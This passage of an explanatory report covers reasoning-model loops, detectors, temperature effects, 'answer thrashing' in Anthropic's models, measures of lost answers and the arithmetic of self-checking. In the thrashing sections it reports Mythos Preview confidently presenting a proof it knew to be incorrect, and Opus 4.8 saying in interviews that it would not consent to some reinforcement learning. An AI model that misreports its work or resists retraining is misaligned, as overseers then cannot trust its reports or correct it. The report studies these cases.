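Here r is the average score in runs that don't loop. Suppose a suspicious sentence adds 2 to the total and an ordinary one subtracts 1. Two ordinary sentences cancel out one suspicious sentence, but ten suspicious sentences in a row bring the total to 20. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

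In tests on eight open models, the detector caught 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops before the text repeated. On average, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of the runs that didn't loop.

These false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the detector caught 74 per cent of loops and had a false alarm rate of 24 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 runs were going to loop, it would catch 74 of them but also interrupt 216 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

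Duan and colleagues also tried to break the loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and answer. Reasoning ended within 4,000 tokens in 58 to 82 per cent of runs, depending on the model, when they waited until sentences had repeated three times, and in 66 to 88 per cent when they acted on the early alarm. With only 50 runs per model, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

The test measured whether the model finished, not whether its answer was right. A model told to conclude might report that the farmyard is impossible, or it might answer "−2 chickens".

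### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less. At temperature 0, the looping rates for the R1-Distill-Qwen models were 76 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters, 49 per cent with 7 billion and 37 per cent with 32 billion. Larger models also looped less in the maze. On an easier version, a one-layer model returned from the junction to the start about 53 times on average, a two-layer model about 10 times and a twelve-layer model not at all.

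Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant correlation between a model's size and how easily it loops. Their figures are easier to reconcile with those of Pipis and colleagues when split by type of loop. The table shows the rates at temperature 0.6.

| Family and type of loop | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, statement | 44.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
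| R1-Distill-Qwen, numerical | 17.1% | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, statement | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3, numerical | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |

Statement loops became less common as models got larger in both families. In Qwen3, numerical loops became more common by about the same amount, so the total hardly changed. AIME problems don't require hundreds of decimal places, so numerical loops have little chance to appear in them.

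Other differences between the studies matter. Duan and colleagues compared models from different families, and training can have a larger effect than size. Two models with 8 billion parameters, both trained on DeepSeek's traces, looped on 15 and 41 per cent of LoopBench problems. Duan and colleagues also used a penalty that makes recently used tokens less probable, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The benefit of size may also level off. At temperature 0.1, the R1-Distill-Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters both had a statement-loop rate of 45 per cent.

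A third study supports the view that larger models loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts how many failed attempts on AIME 2025 restart from a step the model had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, the share was 83 per cent for the R1-Distill-Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 52 per cent for 7 billion and 44 per cent for 14 billion. The measure doesn't depend on repeated wording, so the trend seems to include semantic loops. The comparison is imperfect because larger models fail on different problems.

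A model that starts fewer loops isn't necessarily better at escaping them. In the Pythia family, which has no reasoning training, Farid found that larger models needed a higher temperature to escape. For loops of up to 16 repetitions, the temperature that gave an even chance of escape rose from 0.43 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.64 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Both models are far smaller than the reasoning models in the other studies.

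### What a higher temperature fixes

The earlier example with p = 0.3 and n = 5 shows why temperature matters so much. If an option has probability q at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to q^(1/T). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the most likely option even more likely. The table treats each step as a single token and assumes that earlier steps back don't affect later ones.

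| Temperature | Chance of stepping back | Chance of doing so ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6 in a million |
| 0.5 | 48% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With the same learned probabilities, a model that would almost never step back ten times in a row at temperature 1 will always do so at temperature 0.

Raising the temperature doesn't help the model identify the right step. At temperature 1, it leaves the junction sooner, but it still gives each of the five paths the same probability, so it picks a wrong one four times out of five. In a version of the maze where the training walks also tried wrong paths, the model reached the goal 72 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. In tests on real models, the OpenThinker students mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote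 longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

On LoopBench, more random sampling was much more effective against statement loops than against numerical loops. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61 per cent at temperature 0.1 to 4 per cent at temperature 1, while numerical loops fell only from 31 to 15 per cent. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20 to 39 per cent. Duan and colleagues also let the models choose from more tokens at the higher temperatures, so temperature may not account for the whole change.

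Too much randomness also causes errors. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1, to avoid both endless repetition and incoherent text. In Farid's test of Qwen3-0.6B, the model reached the answer within its budget in 28 per cent of runs at temperature 0.2, 61 per cent at 0.6 and 22 per cent at 1.0. The test used only 18 problems, so the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance.

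For the farmyard with 44 legs, a higher temperature could make the model more likely to end the loop correctly by writing that the problem is impossible. It could also make the model more likely to misread the number of legs and give an ordinary answer. Both runs would count as finished, so a lower loop rate doesn't by itself show that a model handles impossible problems better.

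## When a model knows the answer but keeps writing another

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a testing report, the *System Card*, which describes a failure called "answer thrashing". The model's working settles on one answer, but the model keeps writing another. Each time, it writes that it has made a mistake, tries to correct it, and often makes the same mistake again.

In a false rejection, the model judges a sound result to be wrong, such as when it rejects correct arithmetic because the answer is −2 chickens. In answer thrashing, the model correctly recognizes that it has written the wrong number but can't reliably write the right one, so more checking doesn't help.

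### Twenty-four in the working, forty-eight in the answer

The example in the card is an abridged trace in which Opus 4.6 has to find the area of a triangle. The last step is to solve

−½S = −12

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model first writes S = 48, then calculates (−12)(−2) = 24 and corrects S to 24. On the next line, it gives 48 cm² as its final answer. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", apologizes, switches between the two numbers several more times and suggests that a demon has possessed it. Its closing lines repeat the correct step, S = 24, and then give the area as 48.

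The excerpt shows the multiplication written out twice, and the result is 24 both times. 48 appears mostly where the model states its answer. This differs from the loop that Pipis and colleagues found in OpenThinker3-1.5B, where the model made the same mistake in its working after every restart.

### How a wrong label could cause the conflict

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on training problems with a wrong label, where the reference answer used to assign rewards was incorrect. In the triangle problem, for example, the correct answer is 24, but training had given the model a higher reward for answering 48.

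DeepSeek's group comparison for R1-Zero shows how this could work, although Anthropic's method may differ. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts answer 48 and get a reward of 1, while the other 14 get 0. Those two then score +2.65 and the others −0.38. If one of the two derived 24 before answering 48, training also makes that correct derivation more probable. A model could learn this way to work out 24 and then write 48. Anthropic did not test this inference from the reward formula, but it matches the closing lines of the trace.

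Anthropic's researchers also used an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contribute to an output, to trace the written "48" back through the model. They found a feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. They also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

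Both results suggest that the model had memorized the wrong answer. However, they come from a single transcript, and the oracle's descriptions are generated text, which can be wrong.

The memorized 48 resembles the first guesses that Dang and colleagues studied. Those guesses made models doubt their correct calculations, whereas Opus 4.6 expressed little doubt about its multiplication and still answered 48.

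Training on problems with impossible values could produce the same conflict. Rewarding a model for the reference answer to GSM-Hard's Pokémon problem, for example, would train it to give an answer that its own working contradicts.

### Variable names and empty lists

Wrong labels don't explain every case. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports thrashing on variable names in code as well as on answers, which are often numbers. It concludes that memorized sequences of any kind can cause the behaviour. The card also describes the behaviour more narrowly, as intending to write one word and producing another.

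*Answer Thrashing*, a web page summarizing the findings on Mythos Preview, describes the card's two examples. In one, the model keeps writing 81.0 mW when the answer should be 405 or 810 mW. This case is less clear than the triangle, because the working doesn't seem to have settled on a single value. In the other, the model tries to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly produces "UseFieldNameByDefault". Both names start with "Use", and a model generates a long name in several pieces, so after "Use" it could continue with a familiar name instead of the intended one.

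Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01 per cent of transcripts, and that it was about 70 per cent less frequent in the training of Mythos Preview than in that of Opus 4.6. If the 0.01 per cent refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.033 per cent, and a million training transcripts would contain about 100 cases for Mythos Preview and 330 for Opus 4.6.

In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and completed its task or gave the correct output. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic doesn't give percentages for these outcomes. In the triangle problem, the model gave a wrong answer that its own working contradicted. A program that compared only the final answer with the faulty label would have marked that answer correct.

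The behaviour, which Anthropic had also seen in Opus 4.5, seems to be largely confined to training. Anthropic found no distressed reasoning of this kind when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests, and it expected such cases to be rare outside training for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

### What the emotion readings show

The capital letters and apologies in these traces look like distress, so Anthropic checked whether anything inside Opus 4.6 corresponded to them. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text. Three features were relevant:

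- A feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many other long traces that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes.
- A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts.
- A feature for frustration was active in some thrashing transcripts and in other episodes where the model was stuck.

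In one of those other episodes, the model was trying to evaluate an integral I. Its algebra gave

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = π²/3 − π²/3 + I = I

which is true but useless. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and the frustration feature was active, although there was no second answer to switch to.

The panic feature is a poor sign of thrashing. It was active in about 1 in 200 episodes, while thrashing in Opus 4.6 occurs in an estimated 1 in 3,000. Even if the feature were active in every thrashing episode, only about 1 in 15 episodes with an active panic feature would involve thrashing.

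Anthropic averaged readings from Mythos Preview over 40 examples of thrashing. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern.

This timing shows that the internal activity changes along with the behaviour, but not that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), discussed below, offers evidence for and against taking such readings seriously. Representations of emotion concepts appear to influence what a model does, but they also respond to the surface meaning of the text. A model that has just written "AAGGH" might show high readings for frustration because of that word. A rise before the first outburst would be harder to explain this way, but averages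 over 40 examples may not show clearly which came first.

Anthropic also followed these readings through two long failures that did not involve thrashing. In the first, Mythos Preview had to prove an algebraic inequality that was unprovable as stated. It quickly recognized that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove the inequality anyway. The reading for "desperate" rose as its attempts failed and dropped when it settled on proving a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked that approach 56 times, then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

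In the second case, a command-line tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get a result from it. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, while the reading for "desperate" rose gradually. Towards the end, the model repeatedly redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

### What later cards track instead

Anthropic's later cards describe related behaviour under other names. The card for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports "sustained uncertainty", in which the model keeps changing its mind, and occasional frustrated outbursts. In the card's example, the model is deciding which local web addresses a program should recognize. It repeatedly declares a decision final and then reopens it, before returning to an earlier choice. Nothing in the excerpt suggests that the model intended to write one option and wrote another.

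Both behaviours became less common by the end of training. Anthropic believes this was a real improvement, not just a change in how the model expressed itself, because nothing in training penalized such expressions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defines sustained uncertainty as at least ten reversals, in which the model commits to an answer and then abandons it. In its example, Opus 5 finds two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and makes 30 reversals before choosing one. The question's ambiguity may explain the reversals, but in the triangle problem only one answer followed from the working.

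| Model | Behaviour | Estimated frequency in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | About 0.03%, implied by the comparison with Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | About 0.01% |
| Opus 4.8 | At least ten reversals | Above 10% early in training, lower later |
| Opus 5 | At least ten reversals | Never above 4% |

The percentages for reversals are much higher, but this doesn't mean that thrashing increased. A count of reversals includes cases where the model is uncertain between two answers. It could also include a long thrashing episode, but it would miss one in which the model recovered after a few attempts.

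Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) and its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no separate section on answer thrashing. Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during training than other recent models. Thrashing may have become rarer, or Anthropic may now count it under broader headings.

### A fault in training or a matter of welfare

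Answer thrashing plausibly occurs because, when the model is about to state its answer, the memorized sequence makes "48" more probable while the working makes "24" more probable. If the model writes "48", it finds the mistake at its next check, but the wrong number already in the text may make another "48" more likely, much as repetition sustains a textual loop. Jobanputra and colleagues found a similar gap in base models, whose internal activity indicated a negative result even when they left out the minus sign.

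The outbursts could have a mechanical explanation too. Opus 4.6 wrote that its fingers were possessed, but it has no fingers, so at least some of its wording must come from how people write about typing mistakes rather than from an accurate report of its own state.

This explanation leaves open whether the conflict matters to the model. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has wellbeing but thinks it possible, so it discussed thrashing in its assessment of the model's welfare. When interviewed, Opus 4.6 said thrashing might be a uniquely plausible source of negative experience. One instance argued that if a system can suffer at all, it would be expected to suffer when what it computes conflicts with what it is compelled to do.

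The argument is conditional, and Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at only 15 to 20 per cent. The argument also treats the memorized answer as an outside force overriding the model's own reasoning. But training produced both the tendency to write 48 and the ability to multiply −12 by −2, and both belong to the same network. Someone who thinks of the model as the whole network could describe thrashing as a conflict between two of its own habits.

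The interviews are also weak evidence because an instance that had read a description of thrashing as distress might repeat that interpretation. Anthropic interviewed three instances and gave some of them drafts of the system card or of the document that sets out Claude's intended values. Later models often raise a similar concern, that training may have shaped what they report about themselves.

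Both readings still support some of the same remedies. In at least two of three interviews, Opus 4.8 said it would not consent to reinforcement learning on tasks known to be broken if the training could cause distress or change its values. Correcting a wrong label would address that concern and stop training from rewarding a wrong answer. Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly framed training tasks. Better labels alone wouldn't prevent thrashing on variable names, where the memorized sequence may not have come from a wrong answer.

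## How loops and lost answers are measured

Researchers measure loops in several ways, and a run can count as a loop under one but not another. Some measures use only the text, while others compare it with the right answer.

### Repeated text and unfinished runs

A program can search for repeated text without knowing the right answer. Pipis and colleagues counted repeated 30-token strings, and LoopBench measures recurring blocks of text. Both methods miss semantic loops.

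Lee and colleagues, in *Know When to Stop*, use a looser version. Their program takes 200-token windows from different parts of a trace and compares the five-token sequences they contain:

similarity = sequences in both windows / sequences in either window

A trace counts as repetitive if its score is above 0.4. If one token in twenty differs between two otherwise identical windows, about a quarter of the sequences change and the score is about 0.6. If one in ten differs, half of them change and the score falls to about 0.3, so even this looser search misses fairly light rewording.

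The share of unfinished runs doesn't depend on wording, but it includes runs that were making slow progress. The share also varies with the problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of each model's runs on MATH-500 hit the cap of 32,768 tokens, compared with 7 to 11 per cent of the reasoning models' runs on AIME.

### Forcing an answer after every step

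Neither measure shows whether the model had already found the right answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, test this by making the model answer at every point in its trace:

1. The model writes a full trace, which a program splits at the line breaks into N steps.
2. For each i from 0 to N, the program gives the model the question and the first i steps. It adds the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer, which the model has to complete.
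3. A second, small model extracts the answer, and the program compares it with the reference.

The first step with a right answer is called τ. If the run also ends with the right answer, the N − τ later steps were unnecessary but harmless. If it ends with a wrong one, the model has lost a right answer. For each problem x in a set D, h(x) is 1 if the model lost a right answer and 0 otherwise. The rate of lost answers is

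H = (sum of h(x) over all problems in D) / (number of problems in D)

Suppose a model ends with the right answer on 120 of 200 problems, loses a right answer on 30 and never reaches one on 50. H is then 30/200, or 15 per cent. Stopping every run at τ would raise accuracy by 15 points, from 60 to 75 per cent. The gain always equals H, because stopping at τ changes the result only in runs that lost a right answer.

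Caldarella and colleagues mainly tested five models that reason about images. On six sets of questions, the average gain was nearly 10 points, and the largest was over 20. They also tested two models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text alone. On AIME 2025, stopping at τ would have raised Qwen3's accuracy from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent and InternS1's from 38.9 to 72.2 per cent. The test has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gains were 22 points for Qwen3 and 20 for InternS1.

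No one could use this stopping rule in practice, since it requires knowing the right answer. Its results are an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve with the same traces.

A forced answer can also be right by luck. On a question with four options, five independent guesses would include the right one 76 per cent of the time. Models lost 11 per cent of the multiple-choice answers they had reached and 24 per cent of the free-form ones. This is evidence against luck as the main cause of lost answers, because luck would produce more of them on multiple-choice questions, although the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. A right forced answer still doesn't show that the model had derived it, since Qwen3 got 25 per cent of the AIME problems right with no reasoning at all.

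A forced answer can also be wrong even when the model could have answered correctly. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53 per cent without reasoning but only 17 per cent when its reasoning was cut off at half the token budget. Unfinished reasoning can apparently mislead a model, so τ may come later than the point where the model could first have answered correctly.

### Stopping early without knowing the answer

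A practical rule is to stop once the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps in a row. The table shows the results when Caldarella and colleagues tried this on the image questions.

| Stop after | Accuracy | Average steps | Lost answers (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| 5 unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| 2 unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

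The strictest early-stopping rule removed 70 per cent of the steps, but accuracy fell by 3.3 points, so stopping early reduced waste without reducing the number of lost answers.

The exact rise in H is doubtful. Accuracy plus H should equal the share of problems on which the model reached the right answer at some step, and stopping early can't increase that share. But the sum is 76.6 per cent without early stopping and 82.7 per cent in the second row, so the runs or the averaging must differ.

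The researchers used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to classify each lost right answer as a visual, calculation or logical error by comparing the last correct step with the full trace. Calculation errors were not the largest category for any model and question set, and often made up less than 10 per cent of losses. Rejecting a sound result as impossible would probably count as a logical error, since that category includes unjustified changes of answer, but the study does not count such cases separately. Most of its questions also involve images, where misreading the picture is a common cause of loss, so the proportions may be very different for arithmetic.

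### How much text comes after the answer

Other studies measure waste from different starting points. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts from the first step where the model's trial answer matches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In five models, 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens came after that point. *DyCon* (2026) uses a judge model to find where the correct answer first appears, which was typically well before halfway through the reasoning.

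Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduce the effect of lucky guesses by forcing 16 answers at each position. P(k) is the share of right answers after k steps, and L(k) is the number of tokens up to that point. If k\* is the earliest position with the highest accuracy and n is the last, then

waste = 1 − L(k\*) / L(n)
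accuracy loss = P(k\*) − P(n)

Across six models and four groups of tests, the average waste was 64.3 per cent and the average loss was 9.03 points. The two were weakly related. MATH-500 had the most waste, 78.8 per cent, but a loss of only 1.83 points, while GPQA had less waste, 61.4 per cent, and a loss of 16.98 points.

Picking the best position can exaggerate the loss. If a model's true accuracy were 50 per cent at every position and the researchers tested 20 positions independently, the best position would score about 73 per cent by chance. This may account for some of the 9-point loss.

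A model may need some of the text it writes after the right answer to confirm the result. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the first verified answer as a boundary for analysis but doesn't treat everything after it as redundant.

### Sorting the traces that fail

Reading the traces can show what a model was doing when it failed. In May 2026, Dai and Fan published *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, which tests how well models count identical items. In a later version, they sorted 697 wrong traces by a fixed set of rules, with help from a language model.

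| What happened in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| The answer didn't come from the visible working | 104 |
| The model counted items in its own text, not in the question | 247 |
| The model counted the real items but slipped | 151 |
| The model kept checking until its tokens ran out | 140 |
| The model's answer never reached the final reply | 55 |

In 140 traces, a fifth of the total, the model kept checking its count in nearly identical passes. These traces are the closest to self-verification loops. Sometimes the model reached the right count and then abandoned it, but Dai and Fan don't report how often, so 140 isn't the number of right answers lost. For some models, the visible trace is only a summary of the hidden one.

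The comparison of trace lengths used strings longer than a model could reliably count. The median was about 2,100 reasoning tokens for traces that gave the correct number, 2,700 for those that gave a wrong number and 6,400 for those that gave no number. Nearly all the traces in the last group stopped at the cap, so they would have been longer without it. These medians don't show that extra checking caused the failures, because a hard count can both take longer and be more likely to go wrong.

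*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. GPT-5 was given the problem, the trace and the right answer, and assigned each failure to one of four categories: overthinking, logical error, arithmetic error or other. It had to choose overthinking whenever the right answer appeared in the trace but wasn't the final answer. Its labels matched human labels on more than 95 per cent of a sample of failures.

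For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, overthinking accounted for 19 of 72 errors at full precision and 139 of 265 in a 3-bit version. These are 26 and 52 per cent of errors, or 3.8 and 27.8 per cent of all 500 problems. H also counts all problems, so it should be compared with the second pair of percentages.

The overthinking label covers both runs that end with a wrong answer and runs that never end. In one run with this label, the 3-bit model is asked for the largest eight-digit binary number. Its output reaches the correct answer, 255, then raises the possibility that "eight-digit" means something else, and never finishes.

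Overthinking errors can fall by more than right answers rise. When Lotfi and colleagues made the 3-bit model less likely to write words such as "wait" and "but", overthinking errors fell by 81, from 139 to 58. Total errors fell by only 71, so errors in the other categories combined must have risen by 10.

### Signals for training

Forcing an answer after every step takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues wanted a measure that needed little enough compute to use in training, so they use only the answers a model writes in its trace. A program finds these by looking for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is". They record answer drift when the last of these answers is wrong and an earlier one was right.

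The training method splits each trace at its written answers. It rewards the text leading to a right answer and penalizes the text leading to a wrong one. When the model repeats a right answer, each repetition receives a smaller reward than the one before, so the method doesn't encourage the model to confirm its answer endlessly.

The definition of drift misses some loops. In one of the researchers' examples, the untrained model finds 279, the right answer to an AIME problem, several times but keeps verifying it until it runs out of tokens. The last answer in the excerpt is still 279, so the run doesn't meet the definition, although the researchers present it as drift. The definition also misses cases where the model produces the right value but never calls it the answer.

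Besides repetition, they track five other signals:

- hedging words such as "hmm"
- changes of approach, marked by phrases such as "dead end"
- contradiction phrases such as "can't be right"
- numbers that recur at least three times in calculations
- unusual length compared with other attempts at the same problem

Recurring numbers were the clearest sign of a wrong answer. In the shortest fifth of the traces, they appeared 14.6 times per 100 words when the answer was wrong and 4.9 times when it was right.

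Contradiction phrases are harder to interpret, because identifying a contradiction can help a model correct a mistake. Models trained with the new method used 13 per cent more of these phrases than models trained with the standard method it builds on, but were also slightly more accurate (59.4 against 58.1 per cent).

### One trace on every measure

Suppose a test includes the farmyard problem with 10 heads and 44 legs, and its answer key gives −2 chickens. A model derives −2 at step 10, rejects it, and derives it three more times in different words. After 40 steps of 100 tokens each, it reaches the 4,000-token limit while recalculating again.

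| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A 30-token string that appears 20 times | No loop |
| Overlap between 200-token windows | No loop, if at least one token in ten changes |
| Unfinished run | Yes |
| Steps after the first right value | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Lost answer (H) | Yes, unless the forced answer after step 40 is −2 |
| Answer drift | No, because the model writes no other answer |
| Judge's category | Overthinking |
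| Category in the counting study | Kept checking until its tokens ran out |
| Accuracy | Wrong |

String matching would miss this loop even if the model used the same words each time, because the model derives −2 only four times and the threshold is 20.

The results also depend on the answer key. If the keyed answer is that no such flock exists, the model never reaches it. The prefix method then counts no wasted steps and no lost answer, and the judge would probably label the failure a logical error instead of overthinking.

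### What the step limit hides

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, separate finished from unfinished runs. If F is the share of runs that finish under the cap, then

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished runs) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished runs)

With a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4 per cent of its runs on GSM8K and got 99.0 per cent of those right. It also got credit for 31.8 per cent of the unfinished runs:

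0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569

The scoring program could mark an unfinished run correct because it looked for a boxed answer or a final-answer phrase and, if it found neither, took the last number in the text. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent, but it would have been 37.0 per cent if the program had marked every unfinished run wrong. The 20-point difference comes from unfinished runs whose text already contained the right number, though sometimes perhaps by luck.

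Scoring unfinished runs as wrong combines two failures that need different remedies. A model that hasn't found the answer might benefit from more tokens, while one that has found it needs a better way to stop. Taking the last number in the output as the answer doesn't reliably separate the two. In the invented trace, this method gives −2 if the cap falls just after the model has rederived the value, but 44 if the model has just reread the number of legs.

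The low score is also a poor measure of the model's ability, since Qwen3-8B scored 93.1 per cent under the same cap without a reasoning trace. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar effect in Phi-4-reasoning, which used about 6,066 tokens on average. Its accuracy fell from 72.2 to 53.5 per cent with a cap of 1,024 tokens.

Raising the token cap helps only up to a point. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse.

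A run that hits the token cap might have finished soon after, or it might never have finished. Dai and Fan tested this by raising the cap from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens for the sixteen models that had reached it. Six models then reached a point where they mostly gave wrong counts instead of running out of tokens. Eight still ran out, often on strings of only 40 to 100 items, and the other two reached the end of the test. Some runs had therefore only needed more tokens, but others did not finish even with four times as many.

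Running the same problems with several caps distinguishes slow runs from stuck ones better than any single cap does. If 100 runs hit the first cap and only 20 hit one four times as high, most were slow. If 95 hit both, most were probably stuck, although hitting the higher cap doesn't prove that they would never have stopped.

### A test for loops set off by impossible counts

To isolate these loops, a test would have to separate the impossible count from the minus sign and faulty problem that often come with it. Five versions of the farmyard problem could do this.

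| Version | Solution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 heads, 34 legs | 7 rabbits, 3 chickens | Ordinary problem |
| 10 heads, 44 legs | 12 rabbits, −2 chickens | Negative count |
| 10 heads, 33 legs | 6.5 rabbits, 3.5 chickens | Fractional count |
| Two bank balances that add up to £10, where four times the first plus twice the second is £44 | £12 and −£2 | Minus sign without an impossible value |
| 10 heads, 34 legs, exactly 5 rabbits | None | Faulty problem without an impossible value |

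Researchers would generate many sets of numbers and run each version of the problem several times. For versions with a solution, they would analyse only runs that derived it correctly, so that errors in the derivation didn't count as false rejections. A judge model, checked against human labels, would mark each later rejection and the model's stated reason, which would catch loops even when the wording changes. The final replies would fall into four groups: a report that the problem is faulty, the derived value, some other value, or no answer.

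Running every version with two caps, one several times higher, would help separate slow runs from stuck ones. If 2 per cent of runs on the bank balances and 6 per cent on the −2 chickens were unfinished, researchers would need about 370 independent runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

If the −2 chickens problem leads to more unfinished runs than either the bank balance problems or the problem with exactly 5 rabbits, that would be good evidence that the impossible count itself sets off loops. If the bank balance problems lead to just as many, the minus sign is a likelier cause. If the problem with exactly 5 rabbits leads to just as many, the models probably have trouble with faulty problems in general.

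## When rechecking raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Rechecking can correct a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Its effect on accuracy depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right beforehand.

### Right answers overturned, wrong answers repaired

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right before the check. Suppose the check overturns a share a of the right answers and repairs a share b of the wrong ones. Then

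accuracy after the check = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the repairs. Accuracy rises only if there are more repairs than losses, so (1 − p)b must be larger than pa. Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p < b / (a + b)

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.30, the threshold is 0.30/0.35, or 0.857. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, the check on average overturns 3 of those and repairs 12 of the other 40, so accuracy rises from 60 to 69 per cent. If it gets 90 right, the check on average overturns 4.5 and repairs 3, so accuracy falls to 88.5 per cent. Accuracy falls in the second case because the model has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, and the check is only six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to overturn a right one.

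A model can also lose a right answer by checking it until the run hits the step limit. If this happens to a further 3 per cent of the right answers, the model that started at 90 per cent ends at

0.90 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.03) + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.858

and the threshold drops to 0.30/0.38, or 0.789.

A company's study of its own business software, Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, uses a similar formula but splits each rate in two:

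a = (share of right answers flagged) × (share of those that the model then spoils)
b = (share of wrong answers flagged) × (share of those that the model then repairs)

A false rejection loses the correct answer only if the model then settles on another number or runs out of steps. If a model wrongly rejects −2 chickens, recalculates and gets −2 again, it can still give the correct answer.

### Where repeated checks lead

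If a and b stay the same from one check to the next, accuracy moves towards the threshold, b/(a + b). Each check multiplies the gap between accuracy and the threshold by 1 − a − b, which is 0.65 in this example. Accuracy therefore rises towards 85.7 per cent if it starts below that figure and falls towards it if it starts above.

However, if a run that hits the limit stays unfinished, each further check permanently loses more right answers, and accuracy never levels off. The table gives accuracy after repeated checks, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 throughout.

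| Number of checks | Start at 60%, all runs finish | Start at 90%, all runs finish | Start at 60%, each check loses 3% of right answers | Start at 90%, each check loses 3% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 88.5% | 67.2% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 87.5% | 71.1% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 66.6% | 65.2% |

In the fourth column, accuracy rises to a peak of 73.4 per cent after four checks and then falls, so even a weak model can check too often.

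### GPT-4 as its own checker

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), which many later studies cite, Jie Huang and colleagues concluded that models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside information, and that trying to do so can make their answers worse. According to Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati's *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2025), Huang's group tested two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K and two sets of general questions, and tracked which answers changed.

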